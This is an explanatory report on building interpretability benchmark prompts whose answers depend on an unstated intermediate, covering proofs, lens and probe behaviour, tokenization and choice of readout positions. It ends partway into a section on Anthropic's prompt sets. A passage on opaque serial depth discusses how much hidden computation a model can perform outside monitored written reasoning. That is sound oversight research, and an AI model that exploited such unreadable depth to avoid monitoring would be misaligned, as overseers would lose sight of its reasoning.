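# Designing interpretability benchmark tasks that require a known intermediate step, at a difficulty the model can handle

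## What these tasks are for and what "requiring an intermediate" means

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them many times to compute its answer. People can't read these numbers directly, so some interpretability methods translate activations into a readable form, such as a ranked list of words or an English sentence. Benchmark tasks with a known intermediate step are used to check those translations. Each task is a short prompt whose correct answer depends on a fact or value that the prompt's writer knows but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

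A common example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8, which depends on the unstated fact that the animal is a spider. "Spider" is the *intermediate*. The answer takes two hops, or steps of recall or inference, first from the description to the spider and then from the spider to its number of legs. A method for reading what the model worked out along the way should therefore have "spider" somewhere in its output. The example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which compares three such methods on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate, ranging from two-hop facts to arithmetic and rhyming verse. For each prompt, the researchers decided in advance which concept the model should be computing and where in the text to look for it.

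### Why someone has to know the right reading in advance

Suppose a method prints "ocean, whale, fish" for a passage about a harbour. The model may be working with those concepts, but any text about harbours might produce the same list, or the reader may be interpreting it too generously. Nobody can mark the output right or wrong without knowing independently what the model computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the lack of accepted benchmarks as an open problem and leaves open whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside models, argues that researchers usually compare new methods with older ones by ad hoc tests, which makes it hard to tell real progress from apparent progress.

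One problem with using ordinary text for test cases is that it often gives away the information the method is supposed to extract. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) showed this for verbalizers, methods in which a second language model receives the first model's activations and describes them in English. Earlier work had tested verbalizers on facts such as the currency of the United States. The first model reads some text about the country, and the verbalizer has to name the dollar from the activations. Li and colleagues gave the second model only the original text and the question, without the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, this text-only baseline averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact, level with the better of two verbalizers and well above the other, which scored 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline beat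 both verbalizers, scoring 0.68 against 0.61 and 0.27. A good score on that test is therefore no evidence that the method learned anything from the activations.

(Choosing prompts with an unstated intermediate does not cure this by itself. A verbalizer that recovers the words "spins webs" can think of spiders unaided, and whoever scores it has to allow for that.)

The other problem is that most ordinary text may contain no intermediate to find. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the concepts that their method identified as most active in a model's middle layers. Accuracy on two-hop prompts fell sharply, but on documents like those in the training data, next-word predictions changed much less at most positions. Where a passage did depend on an unstated inference, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the researchers had to work it out afterward, whereas a benchmark needs it specified in advance.

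### What there is to read, and with what

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token's position it keeps a vector called the *residual stream*, and each *layer* in turn reads from that vector and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token. One run from input to prediction is a *forward pass*.

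Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives an architectural reason to expect "spider" to appear inside the model. The residual stream is the bottleneck between layers, so a value that one layer computes and a later layer needs should be in it. For example, the natural way to compute (3 + 4) × 2 produces a seven partway through, although seven is in neither the question nor the answer. This is a good reason to look for the intermediate value, but not a guarantee that it is there, because the model may compute the answer another way.

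The argument also assumes *direct answering*, in which the model answers without writing any reasoning first. A model that can write out its steps may write "spider", which anyone can then read without an interpretability method, and may rely less on representing it internally. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this on a set of school mathematics problems, where suppressing the active concepts hurt performance far more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its working.

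This report often refers to two families of tools, probes and lenses. A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one chosen concept. A *lens* turns an activation into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, so it needs no chosen concept. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last one. The tuned lens first applies a correction, learned separately for each layer, that brings the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, which the Anthropic group developed, uses the average effect, over many texts, of a small change to the activation on the model's output at that position or later.

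These differences matter a good deal on prompts with a known intermediate. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip the unspoken step and show the eventual answer, which is roughly what it is trained to do. It came last of the three lenses at showing the intermediate, though it would rank first if they were judged by how well they predict the model's output.

### Three claims about the spider

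"This prompt requires the intermediate *spider*" can mean that the task needs the intermediate, that the model represents it, or that the model uses it. People easily confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

The claim that a task requires an intermediate concerns only how questions relate to their correct answers, so it holds independently of any language model. If a description of an ant replaces the description of the web-spinner, the correct answer becomes 6, and if a description of a dog replaces it, the answer becomes 4. Without any description, there is no correct answer. A builder who fixes the list of animals and the facts about them can therefore prove that the task requires the intermediate, under conditions that take some care to state. Strictly, the task requires the information rather than the word, since a solver who knew only that the animal was an arachnid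 could still answer correctly.

Showing that the model represents the intermediate requires measuring its activations. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports Jacobian-lens and logit-lens readouts for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, on a reworded version of the prompt. In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" enters the list at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which body parts such as legs and claws replace it at the top. In the logit lens, "spider" becomes visible only after layer 26, shortly before "eight". The information seems to be present in roughly the order one would hope for, but a sentence that merely mentioned webs might well activate a representation of spiders too, whether or not anything depended on it.

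If a model uses the intermediate, changing its representation of the intermediate should change its answer to match. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by swapping the component of its activations that represented "spider" for the one that represented "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. A lens readout cannot replace this kind of swap test because it doesn't show whether the representation affects the answer.

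Their experiment with a Spanish passage shows why. The passage never named its language. The researchers asked the model either to continue the text or to name a famous author who wrote in that language, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens in both cases. When they swapped the representation of Spanish for that of French, the author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation was still in fluent Spanish. The model must have used some knowledge of Spanish to continue the text, but apparently not through the representation that the lens had picked out. Results were similar on eight such passages. A word in the lens readout can therefore reflect a representation that the model uses for one task but not for another. Barez and colleagues make a more general point about probes. An accurate probe shows that information is recoverable from an activation,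 but that information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers.

A proof can show that a task requires an intermediate, but not that a model uses it. A model could answer every question about an animal's leg count correctly without identifying the animal. For example, a lookup table that pairs "spins webs" with 8 and "barks" with 4 gives the right answers without representing a spider or a dog. Such a table exists for any finite set of prompts, and a model trained on enough text could have learned parts of one. Experiments have to test whether a given model identifies the animal on a given prompt.

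### Too hard to leave a trace, too familiar to need one

A prompt can pass the proof and still be useless on a particular model.

The prompt may be too hard. If the model cannot identify the animal, or does not know how many legs it has, there may be no intermediate step inside it for a method to find. In that case, a method that fails to print "spider" is correct, but the benchmark will still mark it wrong. Mueller and colleagues hold that analysing a model's mechanism for a task is meaningful only if the model generally performs the task well, and their results show that performance depends heavily on which model is paired with which task. GPT-2 Small scores 0.92 at working out which of two named people received something, but 0.00 at adding numbers of one or two digits. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.95 on the same additions. A prompt's difficulty therefore depends on the model and the conditions,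 and here the condition is that the model answers directly.

A null result is uninterpretable unless the task requires the intermediate step and the model can do the task. Nanda and two collaborators repeated several of the Anthropic experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using new prompts. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed to replicate. Nanda thought experimenter error and the model's weaker capabilities were both plausible reasons, so the failures don't show whether the lens itself was at fault. The review recommends building multi-hop questions that the model can answer without written reasoning.

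The prompt may also be too easy, in that the model can reach the answer without the intermediate. Nanda sketches how a model could complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" with Paris without first settling on France. Champagne evokes a general Frenchness, the wording evokes capital cities, and the two add up to Paris in a single step. Something like "France" might then show up in a lens without having been a stage in the calculation. Nanda doubts that this explains the results on Claude, where swapping the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. The worry looked more serious on Qwen, where putting in a new answer directly always worked better than putting in a new intermediate. Nanda interprets this as a sign that the facts Qwen could manage were not hard enough and included closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

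The spider prompt may have the same problem. Webs, spiders and eight legs appear together so often in children's writing that a model could plausibly go from "webs" to "eight" without representing the spider. The ant swap is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't take this shortcut, or at least doesn't rely on it alone, but it isn't evidence about other models.

Prompts that are too hard are much easier to catch than prompts that are too familiar, because the model gets them wrong. It can answer a familiar prompt correctly without using the intermediate step. Selecting prompts only by whether the model answers them correctly removes the hard ones but tends to favour the familiar ones, so the resulting benchmark may seldom require the step it was designed to test.

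To make these choices easier to follow, suppose a builder has drafted 400 candidate two-hop prompts for one model, each with a description, an intended intermediate and a single correct answer. The set and all later counts from it are invented. Some of the prompts will turn out not to need their intermediates, some can be answered by guessing, and some will be too hard for the model, but at the start all 400 look about as good as the spider example.

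## Proving that an answer depends on an intermediate

Before running any model, the builder of the 400 prompts can check whether each task needs its intermediate. Let z stand for the intermediate, q for the question and y for the correct answer. Each prompt contains a question and a description d, and the description determines the intermediate through a function h, so that z = h(d). The correct answer is then

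y = g(z, q).

In the spider prompt, d is "the animal that spins webs", which h maps to the spider. The question q is how many legs the animal has, and g is a table of facts about animals in which the entry for spiders and legs is 8.

Kantamneni, Kim and colleagues, in *How Do Transformers "Do" Math?*, use almost the same formula, Y = g(X, I), to describe a model's computation. X is the input, and I is a quantity that the model uses but that appears in neither its input nor its output. Their g is a method that a model may or may not follow, whereas h and g in the builder's formula are facts about animals.

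### Three conditions

A task needs its intermediate if it meets three conditions. The first is that changing z alone must change y, as replacing the spider with an ant does in the leg question. "The continent of the country that makes champagne is" fails this condition if every country on the builder's list is European, because the answer is then Europe whichever country the prompt describes.

Nobody can change the animal in a sentence alone, because the words that describe it must change too. The second condition therefore requires that, given z and q, the rest of the prompt make no difference to the correct answer. That is, if h(d) = h(d′), then d and d′ have the same answer to every question. Any description of an ant can then replace the description of the spider. "The number of legs on a web-spinner that has lost one to a bird is" fails the condition because the answer, 7, depends on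 the lost leg as well as the animal. The builder can fix this by making the lost leg part of the question.

The third condition is that the answers to a whole family of questions, taken together, determine z. For any two different intermediates z and z′, at least one question q in the family must have g(z, q) ≠ g(z′, q). Without this condition, the builder has shown only that the task requires some information about the animal, which may not be enough to identify it.

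A builder checks the first two conditions with altered prompts. Mueller and colleagues attach fixed *counterfactual inputs* to each prompt in their benchmark, only some of which change the correct answer. They point out that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. One of their tasks asks for the name that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing Mary over a random name rather than simply producing "Mary". Similarly, pairing the spider with an ant makes the leg prompt test whether the model can tell eight legs from six, while pairing it with a scorpion tests nothing because the answer is still 8.

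The three conditions compare only the correct answers, not how a solver reaches them. "The number of legs on the eight-legged animal that spins webs is" also passes all three, even though a solver could copy the answer from the description without identifying the spider. Finding prompts with this kind of shortcut requires a separate check.

### One question forces only the distinctions it asks about

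Knowing "arachnid" is enough to answer the leg question because any single question divides the intermediates into groups that share an answer, and the model has to know only the group. If the list has 100 animals, each with 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 legs, identifying the animal takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, but identifying its leg count takes at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

A single question therefore can't force a separate step between the description and the answer. The solver needs only the answer itself, because "thing with eight legs" is just another name for 8.

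One remedy is to ask a question that has a different answer for every candidate, such as the country's capital. A solver can't reliably answer "Paris" without enough information to tell France from every other country on the list. But "Paris" carries the same information as "France", so a solver could go straight from champagne to Paris, as Nanda suggested, and still satisfy the proof.

The other remedy is to ask several questions about each intermediate, as in this small example.

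| Animal | Number of legs | Has a tail? |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No |
| Scorpion | 8 | Yes |
| Ant | 6 | No |
| Dog | 4 | Yes |

The two questions together separate all four animals, though neither does alone. If each question has k possible answers, m questions can separate at most kᵐ intermediates. Separating 100 animals therefore takes at least seven yes-or-no questions, or three questions with five possible answers each. Real questions overlap (most four-legged animals have tails), so a builder will usually need more.

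Suppose the builder applies these checks to the 400 candidates. In 18, the question has the same answer for every intermediate on the list. In another 22, some other detail in the prompt changes the answer. The builder drops these 40, which leaves 360. Of those, 90 have questions like the leg question, where the intended intermediate shares its answer with others. The builder keeps these 90, but records the coarser fact that each one requires (such as "arachnid") and writes more questions about the same intermediates.

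### A state that must serve every later question

Each prompt asks only one question, so writing more questions changes what a solver needs only when it has to prepare for all of them at once. This happens if a program reads the description d first, keeps only a memory state s(d), and then has to answer a question q using only s(d) and q.

If such a program answers every question correctly, and the questions meet the third condition, then descriptions of different intermediates must leave it in different states. The proof is short:

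1. Suppose that d and d′ describe different intermediates, z and z′, but leave the program in the same state.
2. By the third condition, some question q has g(z, q) ≠ g(z′, q).
3. The program's answer depends only on its state and on q, so it gives the same answer in both cases.
4. The correct answers differ, so the program is wrong at least once, which contradicts the assumption.

This is the argument behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem in automata theory, which gives the number of states needed by a machine that reads its input once, from left to right. Here, 100 intermediates require at least 100 states, or seven bits of memory. Anyone who knew which state each description produced could recover the intermediate exactly from the state.

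The argument doesn't show how the program stores that information. The program could save the description word for word. The state after "spins webs" would then differ from the state after a description of a scorpion, even though the program hadn't identified either animal. A tight limit on memory rules this out. With 1,000 descriptions, 100 intermediates and exactly 100 states, each intermediate needs at least one state of its own and so gets exactly one. All the descriptions of spiders then lead to the same state, and that state identifies the intermediate.

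Two practical details weaken the result. First, the proof requires the description to come before the question, as in "One animal spins webs. Its number of legs is". If the question comes first, as in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the program needs to store only the leg count. Second, a program that treats spiders and scorpions as the same thing makes mistakes only on the tail question, so one that is right 95 percent of the time may still be merging quite a few intermediates.

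The larger problem is that the proof does not constrain a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, in this way, because a transformer can reuse what it stored for earlier words. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how each position in a layer can read all the earlier positions in the layer below. At the end of the prompt, the model has the question and can return to "spins webs" to extract only what the question requires. The state in the proof then corresponds to all the activations the model has stored for the description. These include a representation of the words themselves, so they distinguish the intermediates as trivially as a word-for-word copy would. No single vector has to contain "spider", whether at the word "webs" or anywhere else.

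The proof does apply to a recurrent network, which passes a fixed-size state from each token to the next and has to answer from that state. But the state may be large enough to hold a copy of a short description.

### Any finite task fits in a table

None of these proofs shows which steps a network takes internally, because a lookup table like the one that pairs "spins webs" with 8 can store the answers to any finite task.

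Such a table may be much larger than it needs to be. With 1,000 descriptions, 100 intermediates and 50 questions, a direct table has 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 entries, one for each pair of description and question. A solver that goes through the intermediate needs 1,000 entries to map descriptions to intermediates and 100 × 50 = 5,000 to map each pair of intermediate and question to an answer, for a total of 6,000.

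The number of lookup-table entries saved by using the intermediate depends on the design of the set. With D descriptions, Z intermediates and Q questions, a table that answers directly has DQ entries, one for each pair of description and question. Going through the intermediate takes D + ZQ entries, with D to map each description to its intermediate and ZQ to map each pair of intermediate and question to an answer.

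| Descriptions | Intermediates | Questions | Direct entries | Entries through the intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

If each intermediate has only one description or only one question, a table that maps directly to the answers is slightly smaller than one that goes through the intermediate. Using the intermediate saves space only when several descriptions lead to it and several questions start from it. Many hand-written two-hop sets have one description and one question for each intermediate, so a model saves no space by taking the intended route.

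Even in the first row, the storage saved by using the intermediate makes that route more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A model with billions of parameters has room for 50,000 entries, and training doesn't impose a fixed penalty for each one. The model might also combine the two routes, storing the pairings that are common in its training text, such as webs with eight legs, and working out the rest.

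Some evidence suggests that a shortage of space doesn't reliably predict which models form intermediates. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, on a simple form of linear regression. The model sees pairs of numbers x and y related by y = wx and has to predict y for a new x. The slope w is the intermediate, and a single question meets all three conditions because any non-zero x gives a different answer for every slope. Probes often failed to find the slope in the smaller models and usually found it in the larger ones, whereas the smallest models should have relied on it most if lack of space produced intermediates. The researchers suggest that larger models have room to store information inefficiently.

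The regression task also has a solution that doesn't use the slope. From one known pair (x₁, y₁), a model can compute the answer for x₂ as y₁ × (x₂/x₁), which uses the ratio of the inputs and never divides y₁ by x₁. There is no evidence that the small models did this. Models that represented the slope poorly also tended to predict poorly, so some of them may not have learned the task.

### What circuit complexity adds

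Complexity theory provides another kind of proof, which shows that some tasks require more sequential steps than certain devices can perform. It treats a computation as a *circuit*, a network of simple gates. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from input to output, or how many operations must happen one after another.

A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of constant depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. These gates may take any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which are on exactly when more than half of their inputs are on. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines the class NC¹ as allowing depth to grow logarithmically with input length but limiting each gate to two inputs. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

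A transformer has the same number of layers however long its prompt is. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit family in TC⁰ can compute the result of one forward pass if the model's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with prompt length. So no such transformer can solve a task outside TC⁰ by answering directly, at least on long enough prompts.

The standard candidate is the word problem of S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The input is a list of rearrangements, and the task is to find the result of applying them in order. The natural intermediates are the arrangements after each step. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is complete for NC¹. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) explains that this means very shallow circuits can translate any problem in NC¹ into a word problem of S₅. If TC⁰ circuits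 could solve the word problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

Most researchers expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but nobody has proved it, even after a year in which AI systems settled several old questions in the field. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release, and none of their titles announces a separation of the two classes.

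A builder can avoid the assumption by also holding the model's numerical precision constant. He and colleagues note that one forward pass then falls in AC⁰, a weaker class without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably can't compute whether a long list of bits contains an odd number of ones. The word problem includes that task, because each 1 can stand for swapping the first two objects and each 0 for leaving them alone.

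Even if the assumption holds, it doesn't establish hardness for prompts of a fixed length, because hardness results of this kind apply only as the input grows without limit. In the definitions He and colleagues use, the length at which a bound takes effect may depend on the circuit's depth and size. A word problem with 20 rearrangements is finite, so a lookup table can solve it.

It also has a practical parallel solution. Grouping the rearrangements differently doesn't change the result as long as their order is kept, so a solver can combine neighbours in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses this tree of combinations to show that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Twenty rearrangements take five rounds. If each transformer layer could perform one round,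 the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B could combine 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) rearrangements, far more than any prompt can hold.

The tree also skips many of the intermediates a builder would expect. With eight rearrangements, the first round combines steps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. The second round joins these pairs into two blocks, steps 1 to 4 and steps 5 to 8, and the third gives the final result. The solver never forms the arrangement after step 3, 5, 6 or 7. Researchers have found trained networks that compose steps in parallel, so a proof that a task needs many operations in sequence would still not show which values a model computes along the way.

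Trained models fail much sooner than these theoretical limits suggest. He and colleagues trained small transformers on word problems for several groups, using sequences of 8 to 128 elements. Models that answered directly did well on short sequences but fell to the predicted accuracy ceiling on longer ones. Adding layers raised the length at which they failed. For A₅, a group of 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five items, the ceiling is the guessing rate of 1 in 60. Models trained to write the running result after each element solved the problems at every length, but their accuracy fell to the guessing rate when the researchers erased those results.

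This type of proof doesn't cover the tasks that an interpretability benchmark needs. It identifies tasks that a model can't do in one forward pass, so wherever it applies, the model fails and there may be no intermediate to read. It doesn't show how the model solves the shorter prompts that it can answer directly.

### How much can happen between readable steps

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure a model's depth as the length of the longest computation it can perform without producing anything people can read. They were interested in monitoring written reasoning, on the idea that a model with little of this depth has to write out any long reasoning. The same number also describes how much room a forward pass has for unwritten steps.

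The definition of *opaque serial depth* treats everything the model does as one large circuit, with some points marked as interpretable. For an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens. Each marked point has a depth, which is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it from the other marked points that feed into it. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths. Each gate performs either a simple operation on two numbers, such as addition, or a function of one number, so adding four numbers takes two rounds, and a sum over a prompt of T tokens takes log₂ T.

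Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth by following the network's own operations. For Gemma 3 4B, the bound is 6,036 + 10 log₂ T, where T is the prompt length in tokens, or 6,206 at the maximum prompt length. The bound for a 16-token prompt is 6,076, so it allows almost as many hidden steps for a short question as for a long document. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound at maximum length is 11,662.

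The animal tasks need very little depth. The 1,000 descriptions can be coded in 10 bits and the 50 questions in 6. Ignoring gates that only flip a bit, a circuit for the direct table can check all 16 bits of an entry in 4 rounds and combine the 50,000 entries in 16, so its depth is about 20. Going through the intermediate takes about 31 rounds, 14 to find the animal and 17 to look up the fact. These counts leave out interpreting the words, which a real model also has to do. The direct table is much larger but somewhat shallower. Both circuits fit easily within the bound, so a limit on depth gives no reason to expect a model to use the intermediate, and a limit tight enough to matter would favour the direct table.

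In their definition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the model's parameters. Without this limit, a lookup table of every possible input and output would count as a circuit, and a network that carried out a very long computation could get a misleadingly low depth. The limit excludes a table of everything a model might ever read, but not a table of 50,000 entries for a model with 4 billion parameters, so a benchmark builder can't rely on it to rule out lookup tables.

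The measure is more informative about differences between architectures. In a transformer with L layers, activations of dimension D and a prompt of T tokens, opaque depth grows at most in proportion to L(log T + log D). A recurrent network can also perform a serial step at every token, so its bound grows as (L + T) log D. The argument about states applies to a recurrent network, but the bound allows many more hidden steps on a long prompt. Some proposed models feed their internal activations back in as the next "thought" instead of writing a token. If people can't read those activations, each further thought adds about one forward pass of hidden depth, so a bound for one forward pass of a transformer doesn't automatically apply to these models.

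All these numbers depend on which points count as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as a matter of judgment. As one test, they suggest creating situations with a hidden variable whose value the experimenter knows, then checking whether someone can predict that value from the point alone. Tasks with a known intermediate suit this test well. If a lens passed the test at a middle layer, researchers could mark that layer as interpretable, which would shorten the longest unreadable stretch of the computation.

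## Writing prompts around a chosen intermediate

Each of the 360 remaining prompts has a correct answer that depends on an intermediate, but the wording also affects whether a builder can use the prompt to mark a lens right or wrong. The simplest way to get the wording right is to choose the intermediate first, along with some alternatives to it. The builder then describes the intermediate, picks a question and the token at which to read the model's activations, and writes a matched prompt with a different intermediate.

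The documentation of *jacobian-lens*, the code Anthropic published with its lens, includes the example prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The intermediate is Italy and the answer is the euro.

### Choosing the intermediate and its alternatives

A lens ranks the tokens in a model's vocabulary, so it can show an intermediate in full only when that intermediate is a single token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used only single-token words as intermediates in their six sets. On another prompt, whose intermediate was photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens could show at best the fragment "phot". On 126 multi-hop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, it did much worse when the intermediate was longer. A variant called the template lens did about equally well at every length. It builds a vector for a whole word by averaging activations at the ends of passages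 that lead up to that word. The single-token rule therefore comes from a limit of one tool, and a builder who plans to test only probes can ignore it.

Whether a word is a single token depends on the model. Mueller and colleagues used only names that are single tokens in every model they tested. Many tokenizers also have different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. *The Jacobian lens*, an interactive page that runs the lens on a small Qwen model, tracks the wrong form of a word in one French prompt. The prompt, "La saison après l'été est l'", should end in "automne" (autumn), with no space after the apostrophe. The page uses the form with a space before it, which the tokenizer splits, so it tracks only the first piece, " autom". That token's best rank at any layer was 999, while "automne" without the space was the model's fourth most likely next token. A builder should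 list the acceptable forms of each intermediate before running anything.

The alternatives should be of the same type as the intermediate but lead to different answers. The boot prompt is weak if the other countries are France and Spain, because they use the euro too. Japan would work, and so would asking for the currency before the euro, since the answers would then be lira, franc and peseta. Gurnee and colleagues asked that question about their Spanish passages, and swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answer from the peseta to the franc.

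### Describing it without naming it

The prompt must not contain the intermediate, because a lens often shows a concept just because the text mentions it. Gurnee and colleagues gave models a prompt that mentioned a concept, with no instruction about it, and had them copy an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian lens ranked the concept first at some point in the copied sentence on most trials, but almost never did when the prompt didn't mention it.

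A text search catches most violations and is worth running even on published data. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), which reuses two of Anthropic's sets, drops one of the 93 multi-hop prompts because the target appears in the prompt. The search should include plurals, translations and related words, because a search for "Italy" alone would miss "the country where most people speak Italian", which reveals the intermediate almost as completely as the name would.

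The description should also fit only one thing. A strict reader could object to the spider prompt because some caterpillars also spin webs. Extra detail helps, as when Gurnee and colleagues identify Tchaikovsky as the composer of both *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, although either ballet would have been enough.

A different problem arises when the intermediate has more than one valid name. If the builder expects "spider" and the lens shows "arachnid" or "tarantula", the builder will mark the lens wrong, even though the correct answer to the prompt is still 8. Nanda's replication on Qwen had this problem with prompts about implied concepts. The scores looked poor partly because the new dataset accepted only one word for each prompt, even though the readouts ranked related words well above unrelated ones.

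A quick check is to show the description alone to a few people, or to a different language model, and ask what it describes. If their answers differ, the builder can rewrite the description or decide in advance which synonyms to accept. Accepting many synonyms makes the test fairer to a good method, but also makes it easier for a bad method to succeed by luck.

### Asking for one answer that a program can check

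Course notes from Northeastern University recommend turning open-ended questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences with a single-token answer. For example, a researcher can have a model complete "This is a pun because the word ___ has two meanings" instead of asking it to explain why something is a pun. For a model that predicts text from left to right, the blank has to come last, as in "The word with two meanings in this pun is".

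The answer must differ from the intermediate, since otherwise a lens that only predicts the model's output would score perfectly. The text the model would write after the answer also matters, because it may mention the intermediate. A model about to write "8, because spiders have eight legs" may represent spiders because that word is coming up, even if it got the 8 some other way. The Jacobian lens could then pick up "spiders", since it is designed to detect words the model may say later.

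The *oracle-lens eval suite* (2026) directly tests whether a model will reveal the hidden concept, which in this suite is a bug in computer code. For each file, a Qwen model writes eleven continuations, and a second model checks whether any of them names, explains or fixes the bug. Famous bugs came up in 5 to 10 of the 11 continuations, so the suite leaves them out. For the strictest items, the bug came up in none of them. A builder could test the spider prompt the same way by letting the model write a few more sentences and searching them for "spider".

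The choice of question can also determine whether a lens shows the intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages with lines of roughly equal length. When Claude just continued one passage, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and Claude answered 46. When they asked for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude output only "F". The pattern held across eleven passages.

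This suggests choosing a question that makes the model use the intermediate in a further step. However, the first-letter question is a poor test of which number the model computed, because forty-six and fifty-two both begin with F.

### Choosing where to read

A model has a separate activation for each token at each layer. A 12-token prompt in a 34-layer model gives 408 lens readouts, and the top ten words of each give 4,080 places where "spider" could appear. Someone who searches all of them afterward will sometimes find the right word by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore chose one position in each prompt in advance, though they still searched every layer there.

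At a good position, the next word reveals nothing about the intermediate or the answer. The *jacobian-lens* example reads the boot prompt at its second-to-last token, "boot". By then the model has processed the question and the whole description, but the next word is "is". If "Italy" appears there, it can't be a prediction of the next word. At the last token, the next word is the answer, so a lens that only predicts output would show "euro". The researchers read at a line break in the poetry set and at a period in the association set.

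The order of the sentence also matters. With the prompt "In the country shaped like a boot, the currency is", the model processes "boot" before it reaches "currency". It may not identify Italy at that point, and the line-length experiment gives some reason to expect that it won't. But if "Italy" does appear there, it is harder to dismiss as a by-product of working out the currency. Question-first prompts seem the safer default for testing a lens, but the argument about memory states needs the description first.

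Arithmetic can be an exception to the rule about the next word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and applied the lens at the last token, where the next token is the answer, 49. The lens ranked 21 first, then 42 somewhat later in the network, and 49 only in the final layers. Reading at this position did little harm because neither 21 nor 42 could be mistaken for the answer.

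### Writing the matched prompt

The matched prompt has the same question and sentence structure but a different intermediate. The builder writes down the matched prompt's answer before testing the model. If the two descriptions have the same number of tokens, the token positions line up, which makes it easier to move activations from one prompt to the other. A complete record for the spider prompt might look like this:

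| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intermediate | spider (also accept "spiders") |
| Prompt | The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is |
| Correct answer | 8 (also accept "eight") |
| Position to read | "webs", where the next word is "is" |
| Matched prompt | The number of legs on the animal that barks is |
| Its intermediate and answer | dog, 4 |
| Expected answer if "dog" replaces "spider" inside the model | 4 |

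It helps to write several descriptions and several questions for each intermediate. Gurnee and colleagues needed such prompts to build probes that didn't depend on their lens. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate through different descriptions and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. With only one description, the probe could have detected a word in it, such as "webs", instead of the intermediate.

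Another useful control has no hidden concept. The *oracle-lens eval suite* includes 24 "clean twins" of its buggy files. The method should report no bug on these, and its false-alarm rate was 0.005. For the spider prompt, a comparable control might be a sentence about legs that doesn't imply a particular animal.

Suppose the builder now checks the 360 prompts against these rules and finds faults in 75. In 15, the intermediate or a close relative appears in the prompt or the answer. In 35, the model's tokenizer splits the intermediate, and in 25 the description can be read another way. The builder repairs 45 of these prompts by rewriting them and drops the other 30, which leaves 330, each with a matched prompt. Of the 90 prompts whose questions require only a coarser fact, such as "arachnid", 80 remain.

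### Anthropic's six sets of prompts

Anthropic wrote the prompts specifically for its six sets and released them under a license that lets anyone reuse or change them. The sets vary a lot in how strictly their prompts require the intermediate step.

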